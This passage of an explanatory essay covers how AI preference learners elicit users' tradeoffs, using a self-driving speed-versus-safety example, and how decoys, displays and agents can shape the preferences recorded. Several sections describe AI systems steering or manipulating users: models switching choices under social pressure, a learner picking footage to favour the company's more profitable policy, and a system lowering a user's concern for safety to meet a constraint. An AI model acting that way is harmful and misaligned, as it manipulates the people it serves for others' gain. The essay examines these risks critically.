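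The models switched much more often under pressure. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but claimed that the other response was much better, the typical model switched 91% of the time. Wu did not test the same pressure on people, so a learner that comments on a user's choices could have a far larger effect on a simulated user than on a real one, or a smaller effect.

A digital twin is a language model given a detailed record of one person's earlier answers and asked to respond as that person would. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared twins with their human counterparts in 19 studies. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those of their counterparts, and they varied less. A learner tested on these twins would therefore be tested on a narrower range of users than it would have in practice. Chen and colleagues also reported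 that language models given only demographic profiles predicted individual survey answers no better than simpler methods.

Even a twin that predicted ordinary answers well could react differently to a decoy. Suppose a decoy gives Fast a bonus of 0.4 with real users but only 0.1 with their twins. If users and twins both have a true weight of 0.5, both groups choose Fast and Careful equally often without the decoy, and the twins look like accurate substitutes. With the decoy, repeated questions would put the recorded weight at about 0.55 for the users but 0.51 for the twins, so a simulation would miss most of the error. To check for this, researchers would have to show people and their twins the same policies with and without the decoy and compare how much each group's choices change.

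## Better ways of asking, and what a learner should aim to record

To limit the influence of questions, a designer can make them easier to answer, add the effect of the display to the response model, or include extra questions that check for influence. These remedies all treat the influence as an error to remove. If users partly work out what they want while answering, the designer also has to decide what the record should contain.

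### Questions that are easier to answer

Volume removal ignores how hard a question would be for the user to answer, so it can select two options that she cannot tell apart. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) points out that this happens particularly when a robot's possible behaviours are similar.

Information gain avoids such questions without making the session longer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports faster learning with information gain than with volume removal in every task tested.

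Bıyık and colleagues also let the user answer "about equal". If m is the smallest difference in utility that she reliably notices, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(m + u(B) − u(A)))

P(B) has the same form, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With m = 1, a user who is tied between Fast and Careful picks each 27% of the time and says "about equal" 46% of the time. Offering "about equal" reduced the number of wrong answers in simulations, but it does not remove a display bonus. With a bonus of 0.4 for Fast, the shares become 35% for Fast, 20% for Careful and 45% for "about equal", and a learner that fits the model to many such answers still records a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5. Letting people decline to choose may even strengthen some context effects. In 2003, Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson found that it weakened the compromise effect but strengthened the decoy effect.

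Another addition by Bıyık and colleagues shortens sessions. The designer sets the minimum information each question must provide to justify demands such as the user's time, and the learner stops when no question is expected to exceed its minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.03 bits and the user is tied between Fast and Careful. The learner would stop after about 24 answers, when the standard error of w is about 0.05. A bonus of 0.4 causes an error of the same size, so further answers would add little accuracy.

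Under the standard logistic model, information gain tends to pick options that are far apart. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also struggle to compare very dissimilar options, because the options lack common ground. They treat each option as a point in space and assume that the user prefers whichever option is closer to her ideal. If a and b are the squared distances from her ideal to options A and B, then

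P(A over B) = Φ((b − a) / (σ√(a² + b²)))

Here Φ is the logistic curve and σ sets the amount of error. The top of the fraction is small when the two options are nearly identical, and the bottom is large when they are far apart. Suppose the user wants the household robot to reach for a plate at 6 metres per second, and the learner currently guesses 5. The table shows how often she would pick the better speed if σ is 0.5.

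| Speeds in the question (metres per second) | She picks the speed closer to 6 |
|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 | 63% |
| 4 or 6 | 88% |
| 0 or 10 | 73% |

Their method, Info-Synth, constructs a pair instead of scoring a long list of candidates. It places the two options on opposite sides of its current estimate, a moderate distance apart, in the direction where it is least certain. In simulations, it learned faster than random questions, and its advantage over an earlier method of constructing pairs was clearest when answers were noisy. On summaries of Reddit posts, a version for fixed sets of options did about as well as a search through every pair and took much less time. That test used the preferences of one randomly selected person. Nadagouda and colleagues also tuned the controller of a simulated robot. None of these experiments tested whether people answer less reliably when two options are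 very different.

Info-Synth can still produce ties because it always centers the pair on its current estimate. A user whose ideal matches that estimate is equally far from both options, however far apart they are. As the learner's estimate improves, a decoy could therefore change the answer to more of its questions.

### Response models with context terms

A designer can also let the response model include the effect of the other options. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write the utility of option j in a set as

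u(j in the set) = v(j) + Σ v(j; k) + Σ v(j; k, l) + …

The option's own utility and the effect of each other option k are the same as in the context-dependent model that Tomlinson and Benson analysed. The next sum adds the joint effect of each pair, k and l. A decoy effect on Fast makes v(Fast; Decoy) positive, and a similarity effect makes the value for a near-copy negative. A compromise effect makes v(Fast; Careful, Extreme) positive, because Fast is in the middle only when both neighbours are present.

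The number of terms grows very quickly with the number of options, from 32 for four options to over ten million for twenty. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a neural network to calculate the terms from the options' features, and they let the designer limit how many options can interact. In data on how people in San Francisco travelled to the shops, a model limited to single options and pairs fitted almost as well as one with every possible interaction.

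Their real datasets ranged from about 2,300 hotel bookings to more than 275,000 hotel transactions. Twenty answers from one user are far too few to estimate such a model, so a learner would have to pool data from many users. Pooling makes the terms harder to interpret, as one of their invented examples shows. Half of customers want a cola, and nearly all of those prefer Pepsi to Coke. If a shop sells only Coke and 7-Up, each gets half the sales. If the shop adds Pepsi, Coke's share falls to 1% and 7-Up keeps its half. The model gives Pepsi a large negative effect on Coke, even though no customer's preference has changed.

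There is also a limit to what any amount of data can reveal if the learner never varies the set. Zhang and colleagues show that choices identify only relative effects, because raising the utility of every option by the same amount changes nothing. For a decoy shown with Fast and Careful, the relative effect is

α = log odds of Fast over Careful with the decoy − log odds without it

Suppose the learner always shows the decoy and 60% of the choices between the two main policies go to Fast. With β = 1, the log odds are about 0.4, so

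8w − 4 + α = 0.4

This equation has two unknowns, so more than one pair of values fits it perfectly. The weight could be 0.5 with a decoy effect of 0.4, 0.55 with no decoy effect, or 0.6 with a decoy that hurts Fast. The learner cannot tell which pair is right from more answers to the same question. It also has to show Fast and Careful without the decoy, which gives it an equation that contains only the weight, w.

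*Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) gives an example in which the ranking of two options, a and b, depends on the third option in the set. With c in the set, a scores 1.1 and b scores 0.8. With d instead, a scores 0.7 and b scores 0.9. A learner that had seen only the set with c would conclude that the user prefers a to b.

A model based on features could use information from other pairs, but only by assuming that similar decoys have similar effects everywhere. The learner should also show the decoy to randomly chosen users. Otherwise, as with the insurance data, the estimated effect may partly reflect what users already wanted.

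### Checks that expose the influence

A randomised check does not need a full model of context effects. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a decoy raises the share of choices for Fast from 50% to 60%, which is the effect of a bonus of 0.4 at a tie. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version of the question needs about

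n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers, where p̄ is the average of the two shares. Comparing the plain pair with the pair plus a decoy would take about 390 answers to each version.

The designer can do better by giving Careful a decoy of its own, such as a policy at (3, 7), which is slower and less safe than Careful but safer than Fast. If both decoys are equally strong, Fast gets 60% of the choices with its own decoy and 40% with Careful's.

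| Versions compared | Choices for Fast | Answers needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| No decoy, or a decoy beside Fast | 50% and 60% | about 780 |
| A decoy beside Careful, or a decoy beside Fast | 40% and 60% | about 195 |

Opposite decoys double the difference, which cuts the number of answers needed by three quarters. If the two bonuses are equal, averaging the two log odds also cancels them and recovers the weight of 0.5.

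No single user would answer the same question 195 times, so the answers would have to come from many people, not all of whom would be tied. If their weights vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the shares move closer together, to about 59% and 41%, and the number of answers needed rises to about 250. A company with thousands of users could therefore test a display by asking a small fraction of them one extra question each.

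Another check is to ask some questions at random. If the answers to the random questions fit a different weight from the answers to the adaptive ones, either the adaptive questions influenced the answers or the response model is wrong. This check can require few extra questions. For a user at w = 0.5, a random pair from Careful, Fast and Extreme carries about half as much information as the best pair. If a fifth of the questions are random, the learner needs about 22 questions to learn as much as it would from 20 well-chosen ones.

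This check can miss a lasting effect of the adaptive questions, because such an effect would also change the answers to the random questions that follow. Assigning some users to sessions with only random questions avoids the problem, but makes the records for those users less precise.

The learner can test whether the display affects answers by repeating a question in another format, for example with the scores grouped by policy instead of by objective. But many answers will change by chance. Suppose tied users pick Fast half the time in the first format and 60% of the time in the second. Then half of them will give two different answers, with 30% switching to Fast and 20% switching to Careful. Only the difference between those two percentages is evidence that the format has an effect, and the designer would need about 390 users to detect it reliably. Half of the users should see the second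 format first, since otherwise the order of the questions could explain the result.

Starting users at opposite ends of the front needs no extra questions, because every answer still helps to estimate that user's weight. With 20 questions about Fast and Careful per person and the same spread of weights as before, the designer would need about 83 users in each group to detect an average gap of 0.05. The approach works poorly for a single user, because if she repeats the whole session from the other end, chance alone could easily make the two recorded weights differ by 0.15.

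### Looking for a stable preference

These checks can show that a display or a starting point affects the user's answers, but not which answer to keep. One view is that the user has a preference that does not depend on the questions, and the learner should remove every distortion until it finds that preference.

In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), Simonson, whose experiments had helped establish the compromise effect, defended a version of this view. He argued that people also have inherent preferences, which can lie dormant until they encounter or use the product. Someone may choose a medium pillow because it is the middle option. After a few nights, though, whether she likes it depends on her neck and her habits, and hardly at all on which other pillows the shop displayed. Similarly, a user may choose Fast because of a decoy and then find that the car's driving frightens her.

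This view gives a learner a clear target, which is the record that best predicts how satisfied the user will be with the policy. It also explains why decoys often fail when people know the options well. If the user had no preference before the session, it is hard to say what a decoy distorts.

This view predicts, as Plott's discovered-preference hypothesis would, that users who started at opposite ends of the front will converge again once they have driven with their recorded policies for a month and are allowed to switch. If they stay apart, most likely either using a policy has made them like it or they have not bothered to change.

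An inherent preference may be too vague to settle a close tradeoff. A user might have a lasting dislike of frightening driving but no lasting view on whether w should be 0.45 or 0.55. Some of the detail in a number recorded to two decimal places would then come from the session. A learner that accepts Simonson's argument could record a range of weights and narrow it only when different formats and starting points produce consistent answers.

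### Standards for building a preference

According to Carenini and Poole's *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (2002), a 1999 paper by Payne, Bettman and David Schkade compared preference elicitation to architecture instead of archaeology. If people build their preferences, an interviewer cannot check them against an original, but she can check whether they are well built. The 1999 paper therefore proposed a "building code" that lists common faults in the process and a remedy for each.

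One such fault is avoiding tradeoffs, and the swing-weight technique is one remedy. The policies Careful, Fast and Extreme have speeds from 4 to 10 and safety scores from 2 to 8. The user imagines a policy with the worst score on both, and decides which improvement she wants more, speed from 4 to 10 or safety from 2 to 8. If she chooses speed and says the safety improvement is worth 80% as much, her weight on speed is 1/1.8, or about 0.56. This makes her think about the ranges, which people tend to neglect when they state weights directly.

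Another remedy is to tell the user what her answers imply. At w = 0.6, for example, she would accept a loss of 1.5 points of safety for one extra point of speed. But she might not object if this summary were wrong, since people in Wu's experiment with swapped choices rarely objected when a page misreported what they had chosen. It would be safer for the learner to ask about a new pair for which the recorded weight makes a clear prediction.

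Carenini and Poole also draw on value-focused thinking, set out in a 1992 book by Ralph Keeney, who recommends working out what matters before looking at any options. Someone who receives a job offer, for instance, should first ask what she values in a job and then look for jobs that provide it, instead of only comparing the offer with her current job. In the query loop, the user would list her objectives before she saw any policies, so the first pair she was shown could not determine what she thought about.

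Keeney distinguishes fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which help to achieve them. In driving, avoiding injuries is a fundamental objective, and avoiding hard braking is a means to it. He also found that when the value of one objective depends on the level of another, the list of objectives is usually incomplete. For example, a person's view of this year's unemployment rate may depend on last year's because she also cares about the number of jobs lost. If no weighted sum fits a user's answers, a learner could therefore ask what else matters to her instead of attributing the mismatch to error.

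A bad fit may also come from the user's decision strategy. Suppose she rejects any policy with a safety score below 4 and takes the fastest of the rest. She picks Fast over Careful, which implies a weight above 0.5, and Fast over Extreme, which implies a weight below 0.5. The learner records about 0.5 and treats her as unreliable, although she followed her rule exactly. Carenini and Poole recommend identifying the strategy before inferring preferences from behaviour.

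They also distinguish between asking questions to predict what people will do and asking questions to help someone decide, which resolves part of the dispute. A company that wants to know which policy customers will pick in its showroom should reproduce the showroom, including any decoys, because the distortions are part of what it wants to predict. A company whose car will drive the user for years should try to avoid those distortions, because its purpose is to help the user decide.

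Carenini and Poole's argument also counts against some of the efficient methods described above. Systems can reduce the number of questions by matching a new user to similar people and asking only a few more, but this gives her less opportunity to build her own preference. The recommendation may be what she would have chosen after a long interview, but she may not understand or accept it, because she never thought through the tradeoffs behind it. A learner that counts only information gain ignores this benefit of asking. Carenini and Poole suggest measuring how much each question helps a person form a preference, but leave open how to do it.

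Following a building code for preference elicitation does not guarantee a single answer. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen found that even-swaps, a careful method, led people to different choices depending on the order of the steps. Two users with the same starting views could go through equally thorough sessions and end with recorded values of 0.45 and 0.55. Defenders of the code can accept this, since more than one record can be sound, but they then have to explain why the car should follow one record and not the other.

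### Agents that help users form preferences

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, want agents to take an active part in constructing users' preferences. They argue that a user who has never heard of a feature cannot answer even a well-phrased question about it. For example, someone buying hiking boots may not know that tread depth determines where she can safely walk.

They divide features into three kinds, depending on what a user needs before she can form a preference. For price, she needs only a question. For style, she may need examples, because people know what they like when they see it. To choose between two unfamiliar fabrics, she may need an explanation.

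In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. Different people often needed different kinds of help with the same feature.

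Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark with 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. An agent talks to a user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the user picks the target, an item that a real customer had bought or rated highly. Each simulated user knows only some of her preferences at first, and becomes aware of others when the agent asks, shows or explains the right thing.

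None of the five language models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time in any domain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94% of the time when it received all of the user's preferences at the start, but the simulated users picked the target only 28% of the time after a conversation. The models asked many questions and showed examples but typically explained nothing. When Saracay and colleagues replaced one model's descriptions of items with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Several of the models tested already have successors, which may do better.

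In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people software interfaces that an AI system had generated, and asked what they would change. The participants made 332 requests, but some said that they would not normally have considered changing something that looked finished. One said that he couldn't think of anything better once he had seen a polished version. Kim and colleagues suggest showing rough sketches and alternatives first. This is an argument against a query learner opening with a polished recording of its best guess.

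In both studies, the prompts may have created some of the preferences they appeared to uncover. Saracay and colleagues counted a preference whenever a participant wrote one down, but did not check whether she still held it later or would have written a different one after seeing different examples. Their benchmark cannot detect steering, because every simulated user has a fixed target and any preference she forms matches it. With real users, an agent that showed only black sweaters might produce many new preferences for black.

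### Governing influence on preferences

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that AI systems will influence preferences whatever their designers do. They therefore want designers to control how preferences develop, instead of only trying to satisfy them.

They describe a person's preferences as layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. Their model tracks how these layers change along with the person's beliefs and the outside world. It separates what the AI system does from how the interaction presents it, because designers and institutions usually decide the presentation. In a query loop, the learner chooses the pair of policies, but the company chooses the layout. If the layout moves users toward preferring speed, the company is responsible for that shift under this separation.

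The system then tries to improve the person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy certain constraints. One is that the layers should not conflict too much over time:

Σ γᵗ D(t) ≤ ε

Here D(t) measures the disagreement between the layers at time t, γ reduces the influence of later conflicts, and ε is the most conflict the designer will allow. Suppose a user's momentary wants would lead her to pick Fast on 80% of trips, but her values would lead her to pick it on 30%. This disagreement is about 0.19 bits per trip when measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest. With γ = 1 and ε = 1 bit, the system would exceed the limit on the sixth trip.

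A system could satisfy this constraint by helping the user drive in line with her values, or by persuading her to care less about safety, since that would also remove the conflict. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other constraints, including limits on manipulation and a requirement that the person endorse the outcome on reflection.

The proposal permits more than the most cautious rules Carroll and colleagues analysed, but designers have to choose the limits and estimate preferences they cannot observe. Kanwal and Tran present the mathematics as a sketch and do not test it.

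### When help and steering use the same means

The strongest reason to distrust an agent that helps users form preferences is that it has the same tools as one that steers them. A learner might show the car owner a recording of a near miss because she does not understand what a safety score of 4 means, or because the company earns more from Careful. She cannot tell which reason applies from what is on the screen, and she may thank the learner either way.

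One possible safeguard is to disclose why the learner chose the recording, how often such events happen and what the company gains from each policy. Users would then have a reason to discount a biased selection, and outsiders could check it. But knowing about an influence may not weaken it. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues told people that a form for end-of-life medical care had a preselected option, and the option still affected their choices.

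Reversibility also protects the user. The company could keep all the policies on the front, let her restart the questions from another point, and store her earlier records. If a decoy caused a momentary shift, she can then correct the result once she notices that she dislikes it. A lasting change is harder to undo because she no longer wants to undo it. For example, Bob, the conspiracy theorist described by Carroll and colleagues, might never use an undo button even if he had one.

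The remaining option is to record what the user later endorses. After she has had the car for some months, the company could tell her how the questions affected people like her and ask whether she is glad of the result. She will probably say yes if she learned what the safety score meant, and no if she discovers that the company hid a better policy. Her answer carries more weight if she has driven with other policies and has heard from someone with no stake in her choice.

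A user's endorsement of an influence has a weakness, because the influence may have shaped the standards she judges it by. Users who started at the fast end of the front might endorse a weight of 0.6, while those who started at the careful end endorse 0.4. If both groups are equally satisfied after full disclosure and a fair trial of the alternatives, their approval shows that neither feels wronged, but it gives the company no reason to prefer either starting point. The company should therefore not choose the one that earns it more.
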